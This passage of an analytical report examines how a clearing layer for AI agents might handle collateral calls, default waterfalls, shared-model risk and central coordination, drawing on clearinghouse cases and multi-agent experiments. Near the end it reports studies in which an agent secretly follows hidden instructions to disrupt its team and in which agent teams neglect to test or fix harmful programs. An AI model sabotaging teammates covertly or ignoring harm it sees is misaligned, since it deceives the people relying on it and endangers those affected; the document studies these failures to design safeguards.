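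How many jobs stop depends on a rule that a designer might easily treat as a detail. If agents can drop jobs and get their stakes back, each has to drop two, and 20,000 jobs stop. The $80 this releases, plus the agent's spare $100, covers the other eight. If an agent forfeits its stake on a dropped job, it can afford to keep only five, and 50,000 jobs stop. If the layer follows financial practice and puts any agent that misses a call into default, all 100,000 could stop.

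The agents have no market price to push down, so Pirrong's spiral would work through the model's reliability score instead. If the layer records dropped jobs as failures, the score falls again and triggers another collateral call. An operator could prevent this by excluding jobs dropped for lack of cash from the score. Holding stakes in a volatile digital token would bring back the price spiral, because agents would all be buying or selling the same token.

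Speed makes sudden demands for cash more dangerous. Pirrong recounts that after the stock market crash of October 1987, one firm missed a 7 a.m. deadline to pay the Chicago Mercantile Exchange $207 million, and its bank refused an overdraft. Executives from the exchange appealed to the firm's chairman in person, and the money arrived shortly afterwards. Software that enforced a ten-second deadline would have declared a default before anyone could intervene. Agents can send money in seconds, but only if a principal has already given them access to it.

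A clearing layer for agents also seems to have little reason to demand cash so quickly. A derivatives clearinghouse collects cash quickly because prices may move again the same day, whereas the chance that a drafting agent will botch a contract due on Friday barely changes from one minute to the next.

### What the remedies would cost

The table compares some responses to the same downgrade. It assumes that idle money costs 8% a year, that a lender charges 0.5% a year for a promise to lend, and that a failed job loses the full $100.

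| Response | Cost in a normal year | When the rating falls |
|---|---|---|
| Call at once, return stakes on dropped jobs | None | 20,000 jobs stop |
| Call at once, keep stakes on dropped jobs | None | 50,000 jobs stop |
| Require $60 at all times | $160,000 | No call |
| Arrange credit for the missing $1 million | $5,000 | Jobs continue if the lender pays |
| Apply the higher stake to new jobs only | None | Jobs continue with up to $400,000 less cover |

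The constant $60 requirement is a floor, a minimum that applies even in calm periods. Many clearinghouses use floors or buffers (extra margin that members can use up when requirements jump). The protection comes from members having more money in total. If the agents merely moved their spare $100 into their stakes, they would still have $500 each, enough for eight jobs at $60 but not ten. King and colleagues add that very high permanent requirements could drive business out of clearing. Agents could leave more easily than banks because no law requires them to clear.

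Credit costs only $5,000, but the lender has to be ready for every customer to borrow on the same morning. A lender that expected 5% of its customers to draw at once would have $50,000 available when they needed $1 million. It would also be lending to agents whose model had just lost its rating. In 1987, banks withdrew some uncommitted credit lines just as margin calls at the Chicago exchange reached $2.0 billion in a day, compared with about $120 million normally. Even committed lines are risky if the bank providing them is also a member of the clearinghouse. King and colleagues cite a survey in which 27% of clearinghouse members also provided credit lines to clearinghouses, so a member's failure could remove some of the emergency cash. A lender to agents should at least not rely on the downgraded model to run its own payments.

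Slower adjustment deserves more attention for agents than it gets in finance, because agents' jobs are short. If the higher stake applies only to new jobs, the shortfall lasts only until the old ones finish, which takes days. Until then, the layer is short $20 on each old job that fails. With 20,000 failures, it would be short $400,000, a fifth of the amount of an immediate call. On these numbers, a permanent $60 stake is cheaper only if such downgrades happen more often than once every two and a half years.

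Some clearinghouses limit how fast margin can rise, but they treat the limits as flexible. In the 2022 survey, one clearinghouse let the margin on a product rise by 28%, past its daily limit, because margin across all its products had barely changed. The same judgement would be harder to defend for a model that half the market used.

An operator could easily publish its formula in advance so that each principal can calculate the stake a downgrade would require, much as clearinghouses would do under the 2025 proposals. Giving notice of a particular downgrade is riskier, since agents on the weak model could rush to take on jobs at the old stake. The layer could limit new jobs during the notice period.

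Delay works badly when the fault is severe. If a bug made 80% of the jobs fail, the missing cover would be $1.6 million, and even the full $60 stakes would fall well short of the losses. More collateral wouldn't repair the work either. The layer would do better to pause those jobs, return the stakes on any that had not yet gone wrong, and let the buyers find agents that run on different software.

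## Who pays when a member fails: the default waterfall

If a failed member's collateral doesn't cover the losses, someone else has to bear the rest. Clearinghouses decide in advance who that is by setting a default waterfall, the fixed order in which they use up different parties' money. A clearing layer that guaranteed agents' debts would need one too.

### Down the waterfall

Suppose a clearinghouse has five members. Each has posted $60 million in margin and paid $10 million into the default fund, a pool for losses that a failed member's own collateral doesn't cover. The operator has set aside $5 million of its own capital. One member then fails, and closing out its contracts costs $100 million.

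The failed member's own money covers the loss first, starting with its $60 million of margin and then its $10 million share of the fund. The operator loses its $5 million next. The remaining $25 million of the loss comes out of the $40 million that the four surviving members paid into the fund. Each loses $6.25 million and will normally have to top up its share.

This order gives members and the operator a reason to be careful. A member that defaults loses its own money before anyone else does, and an operator that sets margin too low loses its own capital before it can use the other members' shares.

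Now suppose three members fail together, at the same cost each.

| $ million | One failure | Three failures at once |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 100 | 300 |
| Failed members' margin | 60 | 180 |
| Failed members' fund shares | 10 | 30 |
| Operator's capital | 5 | 5 |
| Survivors' fund shares | 25 of 40 | 20 of 20 |
| Still uncovered | 0 | 65 |

The cost triples while the survivors' money halves, because only two of them are left. Even two failures would have left $25 million uncovered.

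Many clearinghouses can then require the surviving members to contribute more, usually up to a limit set in the rules. If the limit is another $10 million each, $45 million of the loss remains. The clearinghouse can next cut the variation margin it pays to members whose contracts have gained value. If it owes them $90 million that day, paying only half covers the remaining loss. As a last resort, it can cancel contracts. *Path-Independent Deleveraging Rules* (Schlegel and Mamageishvili, 2026) points out that cutting gains leaves everyone's positions in place, whereas cancelling contracts ends them. A firm that had bought a contract as protection would lose that protection during a crisis.

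In this example, the two survivors would pay $85 million for the failure of three firms they might never have traded with.

### Nasdaq Clearing, September 2018

Clearinghouses rarely have to use surviving members' money to cover a default, but a single Norwegian electricity trader forced Nasdaq's Swedish clearinghouse to do so within a day. Einar Aas, who was himself a clearing member, had bet that Nordic and German power prices would converge. Nasdaq Clearing's *Further information regarding Member Default* (2018) gives the sequence of events. On Monday 10 September, the gap between the two prices widened by €5.56. The largest daily change since 2011 had been €1.60, and the margin model covered changes of up to about €4. Aas couldn't meet the resulting margin call in full, and Nasdaq declared him in default at 8.20 the next morning.

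Nasdaq then held a closed auction of his positions, inviting four of the market's 166 members to bid. According to BIS's *Two defaults at CCPs, 10 years apart* (2018), the winning bid left a loss of €114 million beyond the collateral Aas had posted. The operator's capital covered €7 million, and the other members' €166 million fund covered the other €107 million. Nasdaq told each member to replace about 68% of its previous contribution, and all of them had done so by 17 September. Any member that missed the deadline faced default itself, according to Solsvik and Karagiannopoulos in *Nasdaq's Nordic clearing buffer almost fully restored after power trader's default*.

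The auction's only failure was its terrible price. According to *Recovery plans, CFTC equivalence and stress tests*, a Risk.net commentary, suspicion quickly fell on the auction process. Nasdaq said it had chosen members that could take on a large part of the position, and had kept the sale private to avoid extreme market movements. More bidders might have offered a better price, but telling 166 firms that a huge position had to be sold could also have pushed prices further against it. Nasdaq hasn't published the bids, so outsiders can't tell which effect would have been larger.

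BIS puts more weight on the position itself. Lehman's swaps were fairly well balanced and belonged to an even larger market, so the clearinghouse could hedge them and sell them over several weeks. Aas had one large bet in a small market that had been shrinking for a decade, and Nasdaq had charged him no extra margin for its size. His portfolio accounted for less than 5% of the commodity service's initial margin, but his losses used up roughly two-thirds of the service's default fund. An operator that sizes its default fund by the margin each member posts could miss this kind of member.

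Nasdaq had another SEK 200 million of its own (about €19 million) in the waterfall, but it was to be used only after the members' commodity fund, so the loss never reached it. After the default, Nasdaq raised margins and put up a further SEK 200 million for 90 days, this time to be used before the members' money.

Finansinspektionen, the Swedish regulator, later gave Nasdaq Clearing a warning and a fine of SEK 300 million (*Nasdaq Clearing receives warning and administrative fine of MSEK 300*, 2021). A Stockholm court upheld the fine, according to PostTrade 360. The regulator stressed that it had not established that an error in setting up the margin calculation caused the 2018 losses. But in a separate investigation, it did find deficiencies in how Nasdaq calculated margins and in the size of the default fund (*Investigation concerning risk management*, 2021). It closed that case after Nasdaq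 submitted a plan to fix them.

### A waterfall run by software

Crypto exchanges have a shorter waterfall, and software runs it. Their most popular product is the perpetual future, a price bet with no expiry date, and traders often use very little of their own money to make one. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) describes a trader who puts up $1,000 to bet $10,000 that a coin will rise. A 10% fall would use up the $1,000, so the exchange tries to close the bet once the price has fallen by 9%. If the price falls 12% before the exchange can close it, the loss is $1,200, and the trader's $1,000 leaves $200 uncovered.

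An insurance fund pays the $200 if it has any money left. Otherwise, the software picks a trader who made the opposite bet and closes that trader's position too, at the price where the loser's collateral ran out. Exchanges call this auto-deleveraging. If that trader had bet the same amount as the loser from the same starting price, the trader gets $1,000 instead of $1,200.

On 10 October 2025, crypto prices crashed. Exchanges forced about $20 billion of leveraged trades to close, according to a report by the exchange BitMEX that Jaupi summarises in *Crypto Derivatives Market Reset After Oct. 10 Crash*. Several large exchanges used auto-deleveraging. The best evidence comes from Hyperliquid, because its records are public. Chitra, Thogiti and colleagues (2026) found in *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* that Hyperliquid closed $2.1 billion of positions this way between 21:16 and 21:27 UTC.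 It took about 16 rounds, although the method's designers had expected a crisis to need only one.

Chitra and colleagues estimate that Hyperliquid took between $45.0 million and $51.7 million more of the winners' profits than it needed to cover the shortfall. Their measure of need uses the prices at which liquidations went through, which nobody knew when each round began, so some of the excess reflects hindsight, though probably only a little. In a replay, their best method cut the excess to about $3 million, and a method that used only information from the start of each round also did far better than the exchange had.

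Hyperliquid ranked winning traders by their profit multiplied by their leverage, then closed positions from the top of the list. BitMEX introduced this method in 2016, and Chitra estimates that exchanges using it handle more than 95% of trading in perpetual futures. This ranking can seriously harm careful traders. Suppose a trader owns $100,000 of a coin and has bet the same amount on its price falling, so price changes matter little. In a crash, the bet becomes very profitable and may rise up the list. Once the software closes it, the trader still owns the coins but has no protection against further falls. According to BitMEX, professional market makers suffered more in October than ordinary traders. By the end of November, the value of open positions on Hyperliquid had fallen by nearly half, while some competitors had recovered. Some commentators blamed its deleveraging, though traders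 could have had other reasons to leave.

Reverre, writing for the owner of the clearinghouse LCH, argues that crypto markets seem to lack a clear risk waterfall. They do have an order of payment, but no layer of members who have promised to pay more, so traders with winning positions take the loss much sooner than they would at a clearinghouse.

Chitra and colleagues give a good reason for allocating losses immediately and by rule. Traders on these exchanges are pseudonymous and can withdraw quickly, so they would pull their money out while an exchange decided who should pay. Nasdaq could give its members four days to refill the fund because it knew who they were. A clearing layer for anonymous agents would have the same problem as the exchanges, while one that verified the agents' principals could let people review the losses first.

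Agents would also complicate the choice of rule. Schlegel and Mamageishvili compare two extremes. Cutting every winner's position by the same percentage treats traders most equally. Cutting only the most leveraged positions leaves the exchange with the least risk but puts the whole burden on fewer traders. When they replayed the October episode across 18 markets, a range of compromises between the two beat Hyperliquid's results on both equality and risk. But within the family of rules they study, only the equal percentage cut gives traders nothing to gain from either splitting or merging accounts. One firm can easily run thousands of agents under different names, so for agents this property may matter more than a small further reduction in risk.

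### Who loses from sharing losses

A default fund is a form of insurance, and insurance works best when the insured suffer losses at different times. *The pitfalls of central clearing in the presence of systematic risk* (Kubitza, Pelizzon and Getmansky Sherman, 2018) examines what happens when one shock hits the whole market.

If share prices crash and some members that bet on a rise fail, those that bet on a fall may not be paid in full. Without clearing, each would bear its losses alone, so it gains from sharing them. Hardly anyone owes money to a surviving member that bet on a rise, so other firms' failures would have cost it little in an uncleared market. As a clearinghouse member, it has to help pay for them just after losing money on its own bets. In the model's severe shocks, such members' expected losses from other firms' defaults increase by more than 2,000% compared with an uncleared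 market, though from a low base.

The 2023 revision, *Loss Sharing in Central Clearinghouses*, focuses instead on the division between dealers whose trades roughly cancel out and customers who trade in only one direction. Clearinghouses generally share losses according to each member's net position. A dealer that has bought and sold equal amounts has a net position of zero, so it pays almost nothing, however much it trades.

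One example in the paper by Kubitza and colleagues has 7 dealers and 14 customers, each of whom trades in one direction with a single dealer. Putting the example's numbers into the paper's formulas shows that clearing one of ten kinds of derivative lowers expected default losses by about 3% overall and about 7% for each dealer, but raises them by about 18% for each customer. The paper shows that a loss-sharing rule based partly on total trading would spread the benefit evenly without changing the overall loss. A profit-making operator might still prefer the existing rule, because the dealers who gain from it would pay higher fees.

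In the 2018 version, more common risk makes clearing less attractive, but in the 2023 version it makes clearing more attractive relative to direct dealing, because it harms bilateral netting more. The 2023 version also assumes that members fail independently, so the 2018 version is the better guide to a shock that brings down many members at once. In both versions, members with one-way positions do worst.

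Many agents are in that position because they only buy or only sell. Under the usual rule, a drafting firm that sold all its work through the layer would pay a larger share of losses than a marketplace that bought and resold ten times as much.

### What would count as default

Before a fund for agents can pay anything, the layer has to define a default. Under a workable definition, a firm that delivers bad or unfinished work first owes money for it, and defaults only if it can't pay. If every rejected draft counted as a default, the layer would have to close out the drafting firm's other jobs over a $100 dispute.

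| What happens | What the agent's firm owes | Is it a default? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misses the deadline | A refund, or the extra cost of a replacement up to a limit | Only if the firm can't pay |
| The evaluator rejects the work | A refund | Only if the firm can't pay |
| The buyer finds a fault after accepting the work | Whatever the contract allows | Only if the firm can't pay |
| The agent follows bad instructions correctly | Nothing | No |
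| The firm misses a payment to the layer | The payment | Yes |

In the earlier example, a $100 draft contained a clause that cost the manufacturer $50,000. Without a limit, the drafting firm would owe the whole amount, and if it couldn't pay, this one small job could use up the fund shares of many other members. With a limit of, say, $200, the manufacturer would bear most of the loss and could decide whether to insure against it or pay a lawyer to read the draft.

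Faults can also emerge after acceptance. Everyone knew within a day that Aas had failed, but a bad clause can go unnoticed for a year, and by then the firm that drafted it may have left the layer and withdrawn its share of the fund. The layer would need to set a deadline for claims and keep departing members' money until it passed.

### Whether another agent can take over

When a trader fails, a clearinghouse sells the trader's positions to other members. For agents, the equivalent is finding another agent to finish the job. Suppose a drafting agent fails halfway through a $100 contract. The buyer's $100 is in escrow and the agent's side has staked $40. If a replacement asks for $130 because the work is now urgent, the stake covers the extra $30. If it asks for $150, the stake covers $40 of the extra $50 and the fund pays the remaining $10. Nasdaq had the same kind of shortfall on a larger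 scale, when the best bid cost more than the collateral could cover.

But a drafting job is much harder to hand over than a futures contract. The replacement agent needs the client's instructions, access to confidential documents and the half-finished draft. The client may refuse to give an agent it doesn't know access to its files. The draft may also contain the fault that made the first agent fail, so starting again could be safer. Handover should work well for standard computing jobs, reasonably well for software with good tests, and badly for work that depends on a long conversation with the client.

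An operator could prepare for this by requiring agents to save their instructions and progress in a common format. It could also pay some agents to stand by, as Nasdaq had agreements with six members to help close out failed positions. The standby agents would have to run on different models from the agents they might replace. Otherwise, they could fail on the same day as those agents, and the few still working could charge any price.

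### When many agents share a model

International standards generally require a clearinghouse to hold enough money to survive the failure of its largest member, or its two largest if it is among the most complex clearinghouses. This is sensible if members fail for separate reasons, but agents that share a model can fail together. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI, says that three model providers account for over 80% of deployments, so the largest must have at least about 27%. In a clearing layer of 1,000 members with the same mix, a fault at that provider could affect about 270 members at once, but the fund would be sized to cover the failure of the two largest members at most.

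A calculation shows why recruiting more members doesn't help. Suppose each member has an independent 2% chance of failing each month, and the operator wants a fund that covers the losses in 99.5% of months. Now suppose half the members use one model, which has a 1% chance each month of failing and taking them all down. Their chance of failing from other causes falls to 1%, so every member is still about as likely to fail as before.

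| Members | Failures to cover if all are independent | Failures to cover if half share the model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 51 |
| 1,000 | about 32 | 510 |
| 10,000 | about 237 | 5,100 |

If members fail independently, the fund has to cover 6% of them in a small layer but only 2.4% in a large one, so insurance gets cheaper as the layer grows. The fund has to cover about 51% of members at any size if they share a model.

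Nagaraj and Lee, Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, prove a general version of this result in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026). In their model, a shared AI model creates a minimum level of severe loss, however many agents there are. Separating agents limits how far a fault can spread between them, but only preventing the fault or reducing reliance on the shared model lowers this minimum. They call their numbers illustrative and leave measuring the real ones as an open problem.

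So the table shows how the risk behaves but doesn't estimate its size. Its assumption that a fault stops every agent on a model is also pessimistic. An hour-long outage might only delay most jobs, and some firms could switch to another provider. A fault that made agents produce bad work that looked fine would be worse than an outage, since nobody would know to switch.

The insurers' estimates are rough too. Trout and colleagues suggest that, in the worst case, an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of economic output if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover. They also say that most of insurers' exposure to advanced AI agents comes from existing policies that don't mention AI and include no extra premium for it. Insurers may therefore already be carrying a good deal of unpriced common-model risk.

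Collecting enough money in advance to solve the problem would remove the benefit of sharing losses. To cover three failures in the five-member example, each member would have to pay $23 million into the fund instead of $10 million. To cover all five, each would have to pay $39 million. Including its $60 million of margin, each member would then have put up $99 million against its own possible loss of $100 million. Sharing would save it only $1 million, which is its share of the operator's $5 million.

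The survivors also have a reasonable complaint. If the three failed members all used a popular model and the two survivors had chosen a different one, the survivors would have to pay because their caution had kept them from failing. An operator could instead require larger fund contributions from members that use popular models, or cap the amount of unfinished work on any one model. Kubitza and colleagues propose a similar rule for clearinghouses, under which the members that gain most from loss-sharing in a crisis would contribute more.

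Trout and colleagues go further and advise insurers to exclude losses from the failure of an upstream model provider, at least for now. Their advice carries some weight because the contributors include people from insurers, brokers and a company that specialises in underwriting AI, all of which stand to gain from selling AI cover. A clearing layer could apply the same exclusion to its fund. The $65 million gap in the example would still exist, but the buyers would know beforehand that they would have to bear it.

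For the most extreme risks, Trout and colleagues suggest a mutual fund among AI developers, catastrophe bonds and government backstops. A catastrophe bond might suit a clearing layer well. Investors would put up $65 million in advance and earn interest on it, but would lose the money if a named model failed. The cash would already be there, and it would come from outside the failing market. A developers' mutual would charge the companies best able to prevent the fault, though a company whose model had just failed might be short of money.

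### Less reason to check

Loss-sharing also weakens each member's incentive to examine its counterparties. In the five-member example, suppose one firm could spend $1 million checking a risky counterparty, which would cut the chance of a failure by five percentage points. If the two dealt directly and the firm held $60 million in collateral against a $100 million loss, it would have $40 million at stake. The check would save the firm $2 million on average, so the firm would pay for it. Through the clearinghouse, the firm's share of the loss is only $6.25 million, and the check would save it about $310,000 on average. The four survivors together would save $1.25 million, more than the check costs, but none of them has a reason to pay for it alone.

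The operator doesn't have enough at stake either. With $5 million of capital in the waterfall, it would save $250,000. Nasdaq's €7 million was about 6% of the loss Aas left. An operator may still check properly to protect its reputation or because a regulator insists. It can also examine a member once on everyone's behalf and spread the cost through fees. Putting more of its own capital ahead of the members' shares would strengthen its incentive, and so would putting some after them. Nasdaq gave that incentive as the reason for its second block of capital.

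For small jobs, there may be little checking to lose. Hardly anyone would investigate a drafting agent before paying it $100, and a layer that kept records of completed work could easily do better. The danger is greater with large contracts, where a buyer would otherwise have asked which model the agent uses, who reviews its output and how much money backs it.

A member's choice of model involves both the incentive problem and the common-model problem. Nagaraj and Lee find that when failures can spread between firms, each firm spends too little on prevention, and the shortfall is larger for firms whose failures would spread further. If the most popular model is also the cheapest, a member that adopts it keeps the saving and passes part of the added risk to the fund. Charging members more for using popular models would correct this only if the operator knew which model each agent was running.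 A firm could declare an unusual model when it joined and later switch to the popular one.

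## Whether a central coordinator catches errors or spreads them

A derivatives clearinghouse never has to decide whether someone did a job properly, so research on clearinghouses can't show how well a central body would judge or direct agents' work. Experiments on teams of AI agents are more relevant because many include a coordinator, meaning one agent that acts for several users or assigns and checks other agents' work. Coordinators prevent some conflicts that separate agents miss, but their own mistakes spread much further.

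### One agent for everyone, or one each

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested what happens when several people's agents need the same limited resource. In some runs, one coordinator served every user. In others, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could message one another. The experiment covered 77 scenarios in four settings, with up to five models in each.

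In one scenario, four researchers had jobs that needed 288 million tokens (the units of text a model produces), but the overnight budget was 100 million. The researchers explained why their jobs mattered, and the agents had to decide which to run. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5, then Claude Sonnet 5.

| Shared resource | What the score measures | Coordinator | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
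| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| Queue for releasing software | Value of released changes, as a share of the best possible | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
| Full clinic calendar | Urgent patient gets a slot in time, displaced patient gets a new one | 84.3%, 74.2% | 70.5%, 65.3% |

In the fourth setting, groups placed a shared food order or booked a trip, and one person made a particular request. The coordinator honoured that request about twice as often as separate agents did.

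The coordinator benefited from seeing all the requests side by side. In the software queue, it released the more valuable of two changes first 97% to 100% of the time, compared with 19% to 49% for separate agents. Separate agents also became more passive in larger groups. With the computing budget, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen.

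In the food orders and bookings, the problem was often timing. Someone sent the request to the agent placing the order in at least 94% of runs, but the message reached that agent's working context before the agent committed in only 47% to 67% of runs.

A shared record sometimes helped agents more than messaging did. In the clinic setting, where all the agents could read the same calendar and patient notes, Opus 5's agents scored 81.0% without messaging and 69.5% with it. In the computing-budget setting, which had no such notes, the two models' agents achieved only 7% and 2% of the best possible value without messaging. A clearing layer that only kept good records might therefore prevent some conflicts without directing any agents.

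### How errors grow under different arrangements

A coordinator can also check work before passing it on. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five arrangements on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research and software repair. They tested 260 combinations using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave every arrangement the same tools and computing budget.

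In the independent arrangement, agents work alone and their answers are joined without being compared. In the central arrangement, a coordinator assigns work to agents over several rounds and checks their results. In the peer arrangement, agents debate one another. The hybrid arrangement has both a coordinator and some direct discussion between agents.

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Error growth along the way | Turns per task |
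|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 7.2 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 17.2 | 11.4 |
| Peer | 47.7% | 7.8 | 26.1 |
| Central | 46.3% | 4.4 | 27.7 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 | 44.3 |

The error growth column estimates how much extra work coordination failures created, based on the text the agents produced. It doesn't mean that independent agents got 17 times as many answers wrong. Counting failed tasks instead, Kim and colleagues put the growth at about 1.1 to 1.3. The success rates in the table imply less growth than that for central teams, which failed almost exactly as often as one agent working alone.

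The 4.4 figure for the central arrangement is also a single value applied to all six sets of tasks, so it can't show where central checking works best. Error growth had no statistically significant direct effect on performance once the analysis accounted for other features of the teams.

Teams with a central coordinator left out an important earlier fact in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for the baseline. They contradicted themselves in 9.1% of cases, compared with 12.3% to 18.7%. A coordinator that reads every agent's work is well placed to notice both kinds of mistake.

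The overall effect of central coordination depended on the task. In financial analysis, where agents could research filings, news and operations separately, teams with a central coordinator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. In a game that required careful planning, they lowered it from 56.8% to 28.2%. One agent could craft an item in three steps, while the coordinator assigned separate agents to look up the recipe and check an inventory that every agent could already see.

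A strong coordinator couldn't make up for weak workers in the web research tasks. For all three companies' models, teams with capable workers and a less capable coordinator beat teams with the reverse. If the same is true of a clearing layer, an operator with an excellent model would still depend on the quality of its members' agents.

### When the mistake starts at the centre

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) contains a simple model of central checking. Suppose n agents each do one job, each job goes wrong with probability p, and the centre catches a share d of the mistakes. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

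*1 − (1 − p × (1 − d))ⁿ*

If each of ten jobs independently has a 5% chance of containing a mistake, the chance that at least one mistake gets through is about 40% without a central coordinator. A coordinator that catches 80% of mistakes cuts that chance to about 10%.

This leaves out the centre's own mistakes. Suppose the centre also spoils all ten jobs 5% of the time, perhaps by publishing the wrong acceptance test. The chance of at least one bad job rises only to 14%, so a team building a single product that any fault would ruin is still much better off with the centre. But the average number of bad jobs is now about 0.6, compared with 0.5 without a centre. Ten firms with separate jobs would be slightly worse off, and most of their bad jobs would occur at the same time. On these numbers, the centre reduces the average only if it spoils all ten jobs less than about 4% of the time.

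The independence assumption also matters. If the centre runs on the same model as the workers, it may well miss the mistakes that model tends to make, so d would be lowest when many jobs go wrong together.

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how far one false statement spreads through a team of agents with a manager at its centre. The statement reached all the agents when it was planted with the manager, but when it was planted with a worker it reached only 9.7% of agents in one software framework and 15.9% in another. Workers hear from each other only through the manager, so the manager can block a worker's error but passes its own errors on to them. The study counted an agent as affected if it repeated or relied on the statement, so these figures don't measure how often the final result was bad.

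Adding reviewers didn't reliably stop errors from spreading. In a related test of six frameworks, a planted error reached every agent in five of them, including some with a reviewer or quality-control agent.

An error can also reach every agent through a document they all read. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, added mistakes to the background material for questions that require several facts to answer. They tested three Qwen models in six ways of organizing the agents, including a hierarchy, a debate and a vote. Average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when all the agents received the mistake, and by about 2 to 4 points when only one did.

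A clearing layer would produce shared material of this kind. If it published a standard checklist for supply contracts that omitted indemnities, a thousand drafting agents could follow the checklist, and every verifier could correctly report that the drafts met it. Without the layer, some buyers would probably have written a better checklist themselves.

Studies of failed runs also trace errors to the coordinator. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in 20% of failed runs of the CaptainAgent system, the manager had given the group the wrong task at the outset. Another system, Magentic-One, has a coordinator that keeps a ledger and flags when agents are going in circles. Detection was more frequent in that system, at 41%, but it did not lead to effective responses. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) argues that the weakness of centrally run agent systems comes mainly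 from breakdowns of the coordinator.

### Why agents in a team check less

Dividing up a job can also leave nobody responsible for the whole. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for it in teams of cooperative agents built on five Claude models.

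One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, sending one home cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on the 100 test patients, because 28 had sepsis and catching the 27 needed to reach 95% would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between catching enough cases and staying within the cost limit.

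Each team had eight coders and a manager that split the job into eight parts. The team's program caught a smaller share of the sepsis cases than the program written by one agent working alone. The gap was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

The most capable model therefore had the largest gap in the first task, but not in a second, where agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap in that task, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps were 12 to 17 points. An operator couldn't safely predict how a team would behave from tests of the same model on its own or tests of the team on a different job.

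To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that the program was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Agents in teams did all three less often. They also tended to stay within their assigned parts, even after seeing harm that a lone agent would have tried to correct.

These three behaviours statistically account for 84% of the average safety gap in the sepsis task, but only a statistically insignificant 16% in the recommender task. Diffusion of responsibility is therefore a good explanation for the sepsis result but explains at most a small part of the recommender result. Because the researchers observed these behaviours instead of assigning them, even the 84% figure doesn't establish that the behaviours caused the gap.

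*The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar effect in tests that passed no live messages between models, which suggests that agents can slacken off without a real team. People also slacken off in teams. In *Less Deliberate in Teams* (2026), students ran tests to check an AI's output in 33.2% of individual assignments but only 13.8% of team assignments.

These results support the worry that members of a clearing layer would leave the checking to the operator. But the experiments compared work done alone with work done in a real or imagined group, so they don't show how much less members would check once an operator was also checking. Members who shared losses would also have a financial reason to check less, but the cooperative agents in these experiments did not share losses.

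### Giving someone responsibility

The unsafe teams in *Aligning AI Teams* already had a central coordinator, a manager that could read all the code but couldn't edit it. In the sepsis task, neither asking the manager to review each part nor requiring coders to report their safety concerns to it closed the safety gap.

Naming one coder as safety lead, responsible for the safety of the finished program and able to change any file, worked much better. In another version, the manager wrote a safety specification for all the coders before dividing up the work. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the ordinary team's safety score, averaged across the models.

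| Arrangement | Sepsis | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with a safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The lead alone did almost nothing for the recommender, so using both the lead and the specification is the safer choice. The two seem to work differently. In the sepsis task, the lead got agents to test and fix the program, while the specification barely changed how often they did so. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the specification made the coders more cautious within their own parts of the program.

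A third set of tests used consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. The equivalent of the safety lead was an ethics lead who was outside the normal chain of command but had authority over the team. With Opus 4.1, this alone produced more ethical proposals than a single agent did.

Paliskara and colleagues also found fixes that let users keep their own agents. For the computing budget, they added a lead and told it to rank jobs by value. With this lead, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator, but teams of sixteen did not. In the software queue, agents that knew the release manager's priorities needed no lead, although Sonnet 5's agents also had to be told to drop the last change. These instructions and a lead together raised the score to 97%. In the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%. The coordinator's rate was 84.3%,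 but it did not have the extra instructions, so the comparison favors the separate agents.

For group orders, giving one agent sole control of the checkout was no better than rerunning the episode. It worked better to have the ordering software block the checkout until the agent placing the order had read all its messages. This rule didn't require judging whether the order was a good one. Of the Opus 5 runs that had previously failed, 73.1% honoured the request with the rule, compared with 45.5% on a plain rerun.

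Telling every agent to be more vigilant is a poor substitute for a coordinator that catches errors. In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) ran 720 episodes of a cooking game with four agents. In most episodes, one agent had hidden instructions to disrupt the team. The others named the culprit in at least 88% of episodes for every type of disruption. In the hardest type, the culprit left ingredients in inconvenient places, and the others named it and described the problem in the same message in only 31% of episodes. A stronger instruction to identify whoever was causing trouble helped with this type, but it cut output by 37.5% when nobody was.

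### Rivals with private information

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes agents under one organisation from agents whose owners have only agreed on common rules. It warns that governance that works within one organisation doesn't carry over to agents with separate owners. Most of these experiments involve agents under one organisation, but a clearing layer would coordinate agents with separate owners.

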